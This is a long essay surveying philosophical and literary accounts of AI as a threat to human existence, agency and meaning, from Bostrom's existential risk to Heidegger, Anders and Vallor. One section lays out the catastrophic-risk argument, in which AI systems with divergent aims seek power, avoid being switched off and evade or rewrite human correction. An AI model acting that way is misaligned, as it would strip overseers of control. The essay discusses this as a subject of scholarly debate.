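# Humanities accounts of AI as a threat to human existence and agency

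## Two meanings of "existential threat"

Philosophers, literary scholars and cultural critics who describe AI as a threat rely more on philosophical argument, the interpretation of texts or cultural history than on measurement or forecasting. Many of their accounts borrow from older writing about machines in general. Most concern people who survive but come to treat themselves as a resource, feel inferior to their own products, hand their judgement over to software, or lose the activities that made their lives worthwhile. Some critics study the fear of extinction itself, including its history and the interests behind it.

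This literature shares the word "existential" with a much better-known debate about whether AI could wipe out humanity, which causes confusion. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, an essay of the same year from the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, replied that the danger is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". The essay argues that as people let algorithms decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and what to watch, they will get worse at making decisions themselves. It also dismissed the catastrophic scenarios as science fiction, because the systems of 2023 could not plan many steps ahead.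 AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, so that reason no longer holds, but the argument about judgement does not depend on it.

### What risk scholars mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard definition. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or leaves them permanently unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. His examples for a single person are death, severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. An existential risk is a terminal risk for everybody, one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

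Much of the dispute with the humanities depends on the second half of that definition, which readers often forget. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom listed four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity could go extinct prematurely, survive without ever reaching "technological maturity", reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good order and later ruin its prospects. He uses "technological maturity" to mean something close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A world government that permanently blocked technical progress would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Bostrom's "humanity" covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, so descendants who were no longer human could carry on its potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses "humanity" in its ordinary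 sense, because most writing about AI is concerned with human beings.

The definition matters in practice because of a calculation. If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, at least ten thousand trillion future lives are possible. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He acknowledges that the calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they occur. He derives a rule of thumb that anyone acting on behalf of humankind as a whole should make it as probable as possible that no existential catastrophe happens.

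### The catastrophic-risk argument

Bostrom's list of 2002 already had an entry for AI. Someone asks a machine of far more than human intelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Later writers filled in the reasoning between the request and the disaster. In its usual form the argument runs:

1. Developers build AI systems that outdo people at most of the things that bring power, such as research, planning, persuasion and writing software.
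2. Some of these systems have aims that differ from ours. Training shapes a system's aims indirectly, and nobody can yet read them off with confidence.
3. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off. A capable system therefore has reasons to gain power, and it needs neither hatred nor consciousness to have them.
4. Correction fails. People notice too late, or the system evades them or rewrites its own code, and they can no longer stop or redirect it.
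5. The loss is irreversible. Humanity dies out, or lives on with no say over its future and no way to win it back.

A critic has to refute only one of these steps. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who have defended a version of the argument against their critics, discuss an "alignment survival story" that accepts the first step but denies the second. In this story, AI becomes extremely powerful, but humanity survives because people succeed in giving it human values. They doubt the story, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones. In other versions of the argument, the danger is misuse by a person with destructive aims rather than the machine's own aims.

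The argument is about who stays alive and who holds power. It does not rely on any claim about how people understand their own lives.

### What philosophers of existence mean

Existentialist philosophers used "existential" for something that happens within a single life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existentialism* traces the movement's name to Gabriel Marcel in 1943 and notes that it never stood for a system; only Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir explicitly called themselves existentialists. These thinkers started from the idea that a person has no ready-made nature and has to become someone by choosing and acting.

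Søren Kierkegaard, writing in Denmark in the 1840s, turned this thought against G. W. F. Hegel, whose philosophical system was meant to give complete knowledge of reality. Kierkegaard objected that such knowledge leaves out the person who has to live. A doctor can tell a patient what share of people with his illness survive the year, but the patient can't work out from that statistic how he should spend the year. Kierkegaard had written in 1835 that he was looking for "what I am to do, not what I am to know".

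Martin Heidegger made this into a general account of human beings in *Being and Time* (1927). He called the human way of being *Dasein*, a common German word for existence. A woman is a teacher by taking up that role, understanding it in some way and going on with it among tools, habits and other people, whereas a stone simply has its properties. Death matters in this account because it limits what anyone can take up. According to *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a reading of machine learning through Heidegger, awareness of death makes choices urgent, and this urgency gives rise to care, the concern with what matters that Heidegger thought basic to human life. The paper argues that machines lack this and that making them larger would not supply it. People can also fail to live up to it by drifting along with what everyone does. To live authentically, as Guignon and Aho put it in *Existentialism*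 (2004), a person must take over her own existence "with clarity and intensity".

Simone de Beauvoir (1947) drew out the moral side in *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, arguing that nothing outside human life guarantees its importance, so people must make it important themselves. In her view, people have something they ought to do because they are not fully what they are trying to be. A being that coincided perfectly with itself, such as a God, would have no need for ethics. Later in the book, she calls failure a condition of life that we cannot dream of eliminating without dreaming of death, but she insists that we must struggle against it without respite. In the opening pages, written two years after Hiroshima, she considers both the atomic bomb's danger to everyone's survival and the burden of a single life.

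In this sense, a threat is existential if it endangers a person's ability to lead a finite life that she must interpret and choose for herself, even if nobody dies from it.

### Whether the complaint is only about a word

Literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021) accuse the field of existential risk of adopting the word "existential" without its philosophy. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they report that they had not seen a discussion of what "existential" means in any interview or essay by anyone in the field.

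That is roughly right, but a little overstated. Their own chapter cites an informal poll in which Anders Sandberg, a co-author of Bostrom's, asked transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology) about the meaning of life and found many "clearly existentialist in outlook". Risk scholars also argue about their definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, and what kind of probability to use, but these are questions about how to measure a loss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, does cover the lived sense, as optional reading. It uses the term "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, for a situation in which people are safe and comfortable but "existentially adrift" because AI does everything better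 than they do.

The fact that "existential" has an older meaning is not by itself an objection to risk scholars' technical use of the word, since physicists also use "work" in their own sense. Bostrom's definition also covers more than Schuster and Woods allow. His 2002 paper has a category called "whimpers", after T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends, in which a posthuman civilization drifts gradually and irrevocably to a point where the things we value have almost disappeared. If leading one's own life is among those things, its permanent disappearance would count as an existential risk. The Scientific American essay, published two decades later, ends with the same line from Eliot as a reproach to people who worry about extinction.

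Still, the definition leaves out every loss that is temporary or partial. A man who lets an app make all his important decisions for thirty years has lost what Kierkegaard cared about, whatever happens to everyone else. Bostrom does not deny that such losses are bad, and says that calling a risk "endurable" does not make it acceptable. But one wasted life counts for very little against ten thousand trillion lives, and his rule of thumb gives no reason to attend to it unless the same loss might spread to everyone and become permanent.

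The two sides also disagree about which potential deserves protection. Bostrom counts biological limitations among the things that mar present lives, and suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Schuster and Woods think mortality and uncertainty give people something to care about, and that trying to engineer them away would "de-existentialize the human". If people stayed mortal and fallible, with modest technology, for as long as the Earth could support them, Schuster and Woods could call that a good future. Under Bostrom's definition it would be permanent stagnation, in the same class of seriousness as extinction. Agreeing on terms would not settle this disagreement. Cremer and Kemp (2024), who study existential risk themselves, make a similar objection in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the dominant definition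 rests on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not hold.

Schuster and Woods overstate Bostrom's view when they write that for him the greatest existential risk is to remain existential. Bostrom says only that a transformation might be very desirable, depending on what people changed into. A life without a fixed end would probably also still have something at stake, since someone who lived for a thousand years would still lose friends, break promises and have to choose one course over another. The philosopher Ray Brassier, whom they discuss, asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as givens, and they answer him mainly with warnings about technology that nobody could reverse. Their stronger argument does not depend on any claim about death. A person can keep her health and income but lose control over how she lives, and under the risk definition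 this matters only as a step towards losing everything.

Waelen (2026), in *Existentialists wanted*, finds a similar gap in the ethics of AI, where philosophers advise lawmakers and developers but few advise ordinary users on how to live. Users may not ask for this advice. *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026) argues that losing the power to decide who they are can feel restful to people, because AI now relieves them of that burden, much as religion once did.

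### Agency, autonomy and meaning

Agency, autonomy and meaning in life are three different things that a living person can lose. Agency is the capacity to act for reasons and make a difference by acting. Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and judgements. Meaning in life is what makes a life or an activity worth caring about beyond the pleasure it gives.

Suppose a woman cooks for her family every Sunday, and the software in her kitchen changes her shopping orders and overrides her oven whenever it predicts a better result. She still knows what she wants to serve and why, and the meal matters to her as much as ever, but she has lost her agency in the kitchen because nothing she does affects what reaches the table.

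In another case, she has the oven back, but over the years an assistant on her phone, which a food company pays for, has formed her whole idea of a good dinner. She plans and cooks the meals, her family eats them, and she looks forward to Sundays. But she has lost her autonomy, because the standards she goes by belong to the company.

Or suppose that nobody interferes and her taste is her own, but a machine can make a better version of every dish in ten minutes, and her family is content with either. She could still cook, and would do it her way. She may even enjoy the chopping. But cooking has lost its meaning for her, and she no longer sees why she should bother.

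These losses need different remedies. A manual switch on the oven would restore her agency, but it would not reduce the company's influence over her taste or give her a reason to cook. In real cases the losses tend to occur together, since someone who stops using her judgement may soon have little of it left to act on.

### The main positions

Writers in the humanities differ over which loss they fear most and what would cause it. Heidegger, in his later work, and the German philosopher Günther Anders held that technology reshapes the people who use it until they see the world and themselves by its standards. Others, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor, warn that people will surrender their judgement to machines. Philosophers of work and of the good life ask what would be left to care about if machines could do everything better than people can. They worry that life could lose its meaning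 even if people kept all their freedom.

Many literary scholars argue that stories about rebellious robots mislead readers about where the danger lies. Cultural critics go further, arguing that talk of extinction serves particular interests, including those of the companies that build AI. Schuster and Woods take a similar view to these critics, and also object to how risk scholars handle probability.

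## Heidegger and Anders on technology that changes its makers

After the Second World War, several philosophers and social critics, including Heidegger, Anders, Hannah Arendt and Jacques Ellul, rejected the common view that technology is neutral and that its effects depend on who uses it and for what. In *'Totalitarian' Technologies and the Transformation of the Political World* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the political theorist Caroline Ashcroft explains that they used the word "technology" for a single practice, which they thought existed only in modern societies and had a direction that nobody chose.

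Heidegger and his former student Anders tried to work out what this practice does to the people who take part in it.

### How everything becomes a resource

In "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), Heidegger starts from the ordinary definition of technology as a means to human ends, which he calls correct but shallow. Before people can use a thing, it has to appear to them as something. A forest may appear to one walker as a place to be alone and to another as cubic metres of timber, and each will act accordingly. Heidegger calls this appearing "revealing", and he thinks technology is fundamentally a way of revealing. He therefore says that the essence of technology is nothing technological, meaning that it is an outlook and not part of any machine.

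For Heidegger, older crafts and modern technology reveal things in different ways. A silversmith who makes a chalice brings out something that the silver and the religious rite already allow for, whereas modern technology makes demands on things. An old windmill turns when the wind blows, but the engineers of a power station on the Rhine treat the river as a supply of water pressure that they can turn into electricity and send wherever someone wants it. Even as part of a landscape, Heidegger says, the Rhine is there for the tour groups that the holiday industry sends to look at it. He calls things that appear in this way *Bestand*, stock that stands ready for use and matters only for what someone can get out of it.

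People soon become part of the stock too. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather, but the timber industry now decides what he does there, and demand for cellulose and paper drives the industry. The chain ends with newspaper readers, whose opinions the press shapes. Heidegger noticed that people already talked about "human resources". He called this outlook *Gestell*, which translators call "enframing".

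Enframing is an outlook, so it can predate the machines it leads people to build. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, reconstructs Heidegger's history of it. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes divided reality into thinking subjects and a world of objects. His successors took those objects to have no value of their own, and subjects set out to master them. Later, people turned the same methods of mastery on themselves, a step Heidegger first recognised in the Nazis' programme of breeding human beings. By then, Friedrich Nietzsche had described reality in a way that fitted this, as forces striving against other forces with no purpose except to keep striving. If that is all there is, nothing has any worth for people to respect, and they may as well use everything efficiently. Thomson calls the result the "optimization imperative", a drive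 to get the most for the least.

### Why this could be worse than destruction

In a 1955 speech in his home town, Heidegger said that people faced a far greater danger precisely when the danger of a third world war had passed, because they might come to accept calculation as the only kind of thinking. In the technology essay he describes the same danger as enframing's "driving out every other possibility of revealing". Thomson explains that people would lose sight of their capacity to find new meaning in things, and would also forget that there had ever been anything to lose. They need not be unhappy. Someone who enjoys improving herself as a resource would regard talk of a loss as romantic nostalgia or a failure to adapt.

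Taken literally, Heidegger's ranking is hard to defend. A nuclear war that killed everyone would also end every way of revealing, so by his own measure it could not be the smaller loss. The claim is more plausible if it concerns what people can notice and resist. Anyone can see that a bomb is dangerous, and the survivors of a limited war could mourn and rebuild. But people have no reason to fight a loss if they also lose the ability to notice it. Thomson adds that the loss might become irreversible if gene edits meant to improve people removed the capacity altogether, on purpose or as a side effect. Such a change would probably also count as an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

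Heidegger found hope in two lines by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, which say that a "saving power" grows where there is danger. He took this to mean that once a person recognises enframing as one way things can appear, she also recognises that there are others and that she helps bring them about. Thomson's example is Michelangelo's *David*. A sculptor who treated marble as stock would make a saleable figure from it at the lowest cost. Michelangelo responded to what that particular block could become, and came into his own as a sculptor by doing so, though neither he nor anyone since has exhausted what there is to find in stone. People can have experiences of this kind today, so Thomson rejects the common view that Heidegger tells them to sit and wait for rescue. Still, Heidegger gives no reason to expect that enough people will come to see things this way in time.

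### Thomson on generative AI

For Thomson, "the age of artificial intelligence" means both a period of remarkable machines and a period in which people mistake a phoney intelligence for the real thing. By phoney intelligence he means skill at calculating how to achieve ends without any grasp of one's own situation. He thinks people made this mistake before they had the machines, by coming to think of the mind as a complicated computer and of intelligence as a quantity one could have more or less of. Once they believed that, it seemed obvious that a big enough computer would overtake them.

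Thomson finds the same outlook among people who hope that a superintelligence will solve humanity's problems, because they want to fix the problems optimization causes with more optimization. He also finds it among some who urge caution. In *The Age of AI*, Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher tell readers that they must shape the future with their values. Thomson replies that the wish to control the future by imposing values on it is a large part of the problem.

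Thomson's most convincing example is cheating. Many students and many of their teachers regard a degree as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work. On that view, a student who lets ChatGPT write her essay is behaving rationally, and detection software will not change her reasons. Thomson would teach students that education is for developing their own capacities, so that they can help with the problems of their time and live more meaningful lives. He is too confident that this would prevent cheating, since a student who loves philosophy may still have three deadlines in one week. But he is right that cheating with AI depends on what people already thought education was for.

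He makes a similar point about Hollywood, where screenwriters went on strike in 2023. If studio managers already think of writers as a cost, even a mistaken belief that machines could replace those writers is enough to start shrinking the profession.

Some of the book is out of date. Thomson did much of his research in 2023 and 2024, and he concluded that superintelligent systems were not coming soon. To see what ChatGPT could do, he asked it to imagine a dystopia in which AI edits people's genes to make them subservient, and a successful Hollywood writer judged the result a mishmash of clichés. One prompt to a model from that period doesn't show what current systems can write. But his argument about students and studios becomes more pressing as the machines improve, because the efficient choice is then harder to refuse.

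Thomson also does not want people to give up the tools. Someone can use a telescope or a synthesizer to bring out something she would otherwise have missed, and Thomson thinks she can use ChatGPT in the same spirit, for example to examine her own hopes for technology. He takes this to be what Heidegger means by a "free relation" to technology.

### What Heidegger's critics say

Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933 and ran Freiburg University under the new regime. After the war he was banned from teaching until 1951. Thomson says in Heidegger's defence that he consistently opposed the Nazis' reduction of people to their genes. Heidegger hoped, "vainly, and even megalomaniacally", to reshape their revolution in his own philosophical image. But his private notebooks contain antisemitic remarks.

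None of this refutes an argument about technology, which could be sound whoever made it. But it is harder to set aside Heidegger's claim, in the 1949 lecture from which the essay grew, that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He left the comparison out of the published essay, but it is still consistent with the theory. If all that matters is whether people treat things as stock, the theory gives no way to distinguish mechanised farming from a death camp. Anyone who applies it to AI will need some other way to tell a trivial use from a murderous one.

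Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, summarise related objections from Don Ihde, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Andrew Feenberg, philosophers who study particular devices and find Heidegger too abstract, too gloomy and out of step with the history of technology. Ashcroft asks what dishwashers and tractors have in common with AI or vaccines. The critics add that if the essence of technology is nothing technological, neither engineers nor citizens can do anything about it, yet people do redesign equipment and use it to win political fights.

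Heidegger's defenders reply that the critics describe how people use particular devices, whereas he describes the shared understanding that people bring to all devices. Li and Hu think this reply has been unproductive. The two sides once argued over the rare passages in which Heidegger praises something modern. Feenberg said that a single instance does not prove a rule, and Thomson said that one was enough.

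Li and Hu defend Heidegger differently, using the idea of a horizon, the background understanding that lets a thing make sense. For example, a student who wants AI to complete her term paper must already know her way around computers, keyboards and search engines. Nobody chooses the horizon they start from, but horizons change over time and none is final, so people can always take up another. If this is right, Heidegger leaves room for hope, but his warning loses much of its force, because enframing could never drive out other outlooks for good. If an outlook can be final after all, people's freedom to move on is not guaranteed. Thomson's gene-editing example at least describes how that freedom could end.

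This leaves open what people should do about technology. Heidegger said in an interview with *Der Spiegel*, which he allowed it to print only after his death, that only a god can save us. Many readers have taken this as despair. Thomson takes it to mean that people need a new understanding of what it is for anything to be, and he denies that Heidegger was excusing anyone from dealing with practical problems. Thomson concedes that the symptoms might kill the patient while philosophers look for the cause, and that Heidegger pays this too little attention. This is a large concession, because a hospital manager deciding whether software should rank patients for treatment needs to know how often it is wrong and who can overrule it, and she can't learn either from the history of metaphysics.

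Heidegger's thesis is also hard to falsify. If people seem content, a defender can say that they have forgotten what they lost, and if they turn to poetry, that the saving power is growing. A more modest version of the thesis could fail if the people who live most by rankings, fitness trackers and AI assistants still valued friends, places and works of art that are of no use to them, and if their children did too. Enframing would then be one outlook among several that the same person can hold, with no tendency to push out the rest. On politics, Ashcroft thinks that events have already gone against the Cold War critics, since life has become more technological than ever without giving way to totalitarian rule.

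### Anders and the shame of being born

Günther Anders was born Günther Stern in 1902 and was for a time married to Arendt. He fled Germany in 1933, lived in exile in Paris and the United States, and settled in Vienna in 1950. His main book is *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956). In *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, a review of the new translation, Dawsey (2026) describes it as four seemingly unrelated essays on shame, on radio and television, on Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and on people's blindness to the threat of nuclear annihilation.

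Anders had broken with his teacher, Heidegger, over what human beings are. According to *Unworldliness* (Bolin, 2024), Heidegger thought of people as always already at work in a world, whereas Anders thought that they arrive without one. In his view, animals find what they need around them, but people have no surroundings that suit them by nature, so they build their own, which may suit them no better. It follows that technology cannot rob people of an original nature, because they never had one, and that their products can reshape them thoroughly, because so little about them is fixed.

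The essay on shame opens with a diary entry from 1942. Anders had visited an exhibition of machines with a friend, T., who fell silent and hid his hands behind his back. Anders decided that T. was ashamed of his clumsy body and, more deeply, of having been born instead of made. A machine's makers work from a design, and they can repair the machine, replace it with an identical copy, or bring out a better model. They can do none of this with a human body. Makers normally take pride in what they make, but T. had compared himself with the machines and felt inferior. Anders called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave people fire in Greek myth. He even claimed that factory workers longed to overcome the limits of their bodies to keep up with production.

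According to Bolin, Anders treats shame less as an emotion than as a symptom, so his account does not depend on people feeling ashamed when they use a calculator. Suppose a translator's agency now gives every text to a machine first and pays her by the line to correct it. She may feel nothing worse than boredom. But if she comes to think of her slowness as a defect, and stops spending an hour on a difficult sentence, she has accepted a standard that suits the machine. Her work suffers, and perhaps her opinion of herself does too, whether or not she would call it shame.

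The problem with this defence is that nobody's denial can count against Anders. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) asks whether we still experience Promethean shame, but surveys would not settle the matter if people can have the shame without feeling it. The claim about standards is easier to check. Chess programs have beaten every grandmaster for years, yet players still admire one another for human play. If the same happened in most occupations after AI overtook the people in them, Anders would be wrong. Some remarks by AI researchers support him instead. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop deep learning, has described it as a new and better form of intelligence than animal brains have. Thomson suspects that some people who built their careers on mathematical ability feel obsolete when they meet something quicker, and he replies that intelligence comes in many kinds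 that no single scale can rank.

### The Promethean gap

Anders thought that each human faculty has its own capacity and can stretch only so far. People can now make almost anything, but they can imagine, feel and answer for only a little more than their ancestors could. He called the distance between these powers the Promethean gap, or gradient. Dawsey lists four forms of it:

- between making a thing and imagining what it will do;
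- between doing something and feeling what one has done;
- between knowledge and conscience;
- between the manufactured device and the human body.

The last of these gives rise to Promethean shame, and the others to blindness to catastrophe. Anders observed that people could bomb hundreds of thousands to death but could not mourn them or feel enough remorse. Since Hiroshima, humanity could be "killed as a whole", yet most people carried on as before. Anders attributed this partly to a belief in progress, which led people to assume that the future would be better and left them unable to conceive of an end. The workplace, which he called "the birthplace of the conformist", had also trained them to do their part of a process without asking what it produced. A man who machines casings for warheads, for example, does his job well if the casings fit.

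Heidegger had considered the bomb less important than the outlook that produced it. Anders never did, and he spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons. He thought people's imaginations were too limited to grasp what they had made, and that they should exercise them. *Transcendence of the Negative*, a study of his thinking about apocalypse, includes a parable in which a man mourns tomorrow's dead today, because after the flood nobody will be left to mourn them. Like the philosopher Hans Jonas, Anders deliberately used fear as a way to see what was coming.

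Socialists have found this frustrating. Anders wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one, and that nobody, whatever their rank, is immune from the gap. Dawsey objects that Anders blames machines and forgets who owns them and what their owners want from them. If the fault lies in human faculties as such, it is hard to say who could resist, or how. Anders did have an answer to the charge that he condemned all technology. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* reports that he opposed scepticism towards all technology as well as blind faith in it. He wanted to find the point at which a yes to a technology should turn into doubt or a plain no. But such a judgement matters only if somebody can enforce it, and Dawsey is right that Anders says too little about who that might be.

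The history of the bomb is some evidence against the thesis. Thomson recalls that in July 1945 sixty-seven atomic scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Truman to demonstrate the bomb harmlessly before using it on anyone, and to drop it only as a last resort. The signers had worked on the project and could imagine the results, so the failure in this case was in the chain of command. The army classified the petition as secret, and Truman probably never saw it.

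AI provides a closer test of Anders's view. The company leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had evidently imagined a terrible outcome of their work, and they carried on with it. Anders could say that their consciences had not caught up with their knowledge. A sceptic could say that they had weighed the danger against the benefits, or expected a rival to build the same thing if they stopped, and that neither is a failure of feeling. One way to decide between these explanations would be to find out whether people act differently once they vividly picture the consequences. If they behave just like colleagues who never think about the consequences, the cause is something other than a lack of imagination.

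### Schwarz on AI and moral atrophy

The political theorist Elke Schwarz was early to apply Anders to AI. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), she noted that people spoke of intelligent machines as either an incredible miracle or horror, and in any case as something nobody could master. She wanted to turn attention back to the people who produce such systems and their responsibility. She warned that people's capacity for moral responsibility will atrophy if they do not exercise their moral imagination.

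Schwarz develops the point in a later essay for the Political Theology Network, *Technological Totalitarianism*. AI systems now sort job applications, act as therapists and make life-and-death decisions. They work fast and on a huge scale, and people who live among them start to measure themselves by speed and scale too. Someone who wants to stop and ask whether she can take responsibility for a decision then looks out of date. Schwarz connects this with an open letter that Anders wrote in 1964 to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Anders told him that we are all children of Eichmann's world, because anybody who works as a part in a large enough machine can contribute to something monstrous without having to picture it. In Schwarz's reading, a society that treats people as components will come to find some of them superfluous, and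 may end up killing them.

Schwarz insists that Anders was no determinist, since he blamed people, himself included, for going along with their machines. Anders said that people's powers of feeling and imagination had stayed much the same while their power to produce grew, whereas Schwarz fears that the capacity for responsibility will shrink from disuse. He could be right even if people used their consciences as much as ever. To support her claim, researchers would have to compare, over time, people who hand moral decisions to software with people who still make their own. If those who had relied on software for years recognised a wrong just as readily, there would be no sign of atrophy.

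Interest in Anders has grown since Christopher John Müller's English translation of the book appeared in 2025. The publisher calls it "eerily predictive of current debates". Dawsey admires the book but warns socialists against taking its relevance for granted. Müller and Schwarz took part in a public discussion called *Are We Still Human?*, and the Political Theology Network published a symposium, *Günther Anders Today*. One of its essays, *Günther Anders as Prophet*, places him among the prophets whom their contemporaries dismiss for scaremongering and lacking rigour. Another, *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, uses the Promethean gap to explain why people treat microplastics and long-lasting industrial chemicals as fictions or conspiracies.

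Many of these readers have worked on Anders for years, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that he was right. The range of uses they find for his ideas is also a reason for caution. Governments agreed in the 1980s to phase out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, even though that damage was no easier to imagine than microplastics. Anyone who explains inaction by the limits of human imagination also has to explain why governments acted in cases like this one.

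### Safranski's fourth humiliation

Rüdiger Safranski, a German philosopher and biographer of Heidegger, gives a more cheerful account of being outdone by machines in *Die vierte Kränkung* (roughly "the fourth humiliation"), which a Bloomberg columnist describes in Mint (2026). The title refers to a 1917 essay in which Sigmund Freud said that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus took the Earth out of the centre of the universe, and Darwin gave people the same ancestors as apes. Freud counted his own work as the third blow, for showing that the conscious self is not master in its own house. Safranski's fourth blow is that machines made of dead matter will outdo people in many or all intellectual tasks. It hurts all the more because people built the machines, which is very close to what Anders saw in T.

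Safranski thinks that the earlier blows did people good in the end, and that this one can too. In his view, people are special because of their spirit (*Geist*), not their intelligence, as they had supposed. By spirit he means an inner life that includes suffering, hope and fear. AI has intelligence but no such inner life. He therefore worries less about machines that destroy or enslave people than about people who mistake a good imitation of humanity for the real thing. His example is E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), in which a young man falls in love with a woman, Olimpia, and goes mad when she turns out to be an automaton. In a milder, real case that Thomson mentions, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that one of the company's language models was sentient and lost his job after he said so in public.

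The columnist in Mint points out that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, although nobody yet understands consciousness well enough to know. He does not think this ruins the book, because it offers reassurance in an anxious time, but that reassurance is weak if it rests on a guess. The philosopher David Chalmers has estimated the chance of conscious computers within a decade at about one in four, a figure that Thomson finds arbitrary and too high. Good evidence that a machine had an inner life would count against Safranski's distinction between people and machines, but there is currently no agreed test that could provide it.

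His answer would be easier to defend if it did not depend on only people having an inner life. People went on loving their children after Darwin showed that humans and apes share ancestors. If a machine turned out to feel grief, a widow would still have her own reasons to mourn her husband, and she would not need to grieve better than the machine. Anders's T. could similarly have said that his hands were slower than the machines at the exhibition but that he had other uses for them.

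## The argument that people will surrender judgement to machines

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, worries that people will stop thinking for themselves because a machine gives them an acceptable answer sooner. She works in virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what kind of character a good life requires and how people develop it. She makes this argument at length in *The AI Mirror* (2024).

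### Vallor's premises

Her case has four premises:

1. People make themselves by choosing.
2. Good judgement grows only through exercise.
3. AI systems that learn from human data return the patterns of that data, which all lie in the past.
4. People who defer to such systems stop exercising their own judgement.

She concludes that people who defer will lose the ability to make themselves, and that their societies will keep repeating what they have already done. She thinks this would be a disaster now, because dangers such as climate change require people to live differently.

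Vallor takes the first premise from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that being human means having to engineer oneself, and called this "autofabrication". She illustrates it in her inaugural lecture, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, with a story from her childhood. She was a bored only child who one day picked up her mother's guitar, and another day her father's neglected Bible. Neither had mattered to her before. They came to matter because she chose them, and she learned that she could make things matter. If an app that matched her existing tastes had filled those afternoons, she would have had no occasion to learn this.

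The second premise goes back to Aristotle. "We acquire virtues by doing," Vallor writes in a passage quoted in a Comment magazine review, and she calls the loss of moral skill through disuse "moral deskilling". In the lecture she compares an AI system that answers a hard question to a robot that a catapult throws onto a mountain top. The landing is impressive, but the robot hasn't climbed the mountain, and someone who rides up on it learns nothing that would help her on the next one. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people become able to perform more of the important operations without thinking about them. Vallor agrees with him about mathematical shortcuts, which free attention for harder questions. But a chatbot will offer plausible answers to those questions too, so she asks which thoughts civilised people should keep for themselves.

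Vallor explains the third premise with the metaphor of a mirror. The learning algorithm and the model it produces are the glass, data is the light, and the output is the reflection. The light also polishes the glass, because the model reflects better the more data it receives. Developers can add randomness to make the output more surprising, but Vallor says this only draws on less likely patterns from the same past. When she asked a chatbot which kinds of stories nobody had written yet, it listed kinds that people had written many times.

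This premise has weakened the most over time. Vallor's test lasted ten minutes and used a model from 2024. Programs that learned the board game Go by playing against themselves had already found moves that no human master taught them. Developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which rewards good solutions even if nobody has written them down before. The premise is more plausible for questions without checkable answers, such as how to repair a friendship or what a country owes its poor, because a model must rely mostly on what people have already written and approved.

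Vallor's conclusion about individuals does not depend on the premise, because a person who deferred to an original machine would get no more practice at judging than one who deferred to an unoriginal machine. Vallor recognises this, and says the worst case would be if the next generation of AI could reliably do all the work of a mind.

She supports the fourth premise mostly by describing motives. Companies want to get from data to decision in seconds, and people are slow and unpredictable. Employees who discuss a problem might decide that the profitable solution is unethical, or that there was no problem to solve. Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, adds that people defer more readily if they have already accepted a low estimate of themselves. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that "outperform humans at most economically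 valuable work". Anyone who takes that as the measure of intelligence will see an ordinary person as a slow and inefficient machine. Anders described the same comparison, but Vallor gives more attention to who profits from it. She argues that it is hard for a government to force people to give up their agency and much easier to persuade them that it is worthless.

She does not oppose AI itself. She wants it to find early signs of cancer and sepsis, and would be glad never to file another tax form. She thinks the danger comes from people who had stopped valuing their own thinking before AI arrived.

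### The aliens' offer

In *AI becoming sentient is risky, but that's not the big threat*, an essay for BBC Science Focus, Vallor (2023) asks readers to imagine that aliens land and offer a choice. Either the aliens invade and people take their chances resisting, or the aliens replace everyone with doubles and then leave the planet alone. The doubles eat, talk and work as people do, but they cannot think independently or break with the patterns of the past, and they want only to reproduce the existing order efficiently. Vallor asks whether replacement is better or worse than the danger of extinction. She does not answer, but she says that people are turning into the doubles by their own consent.

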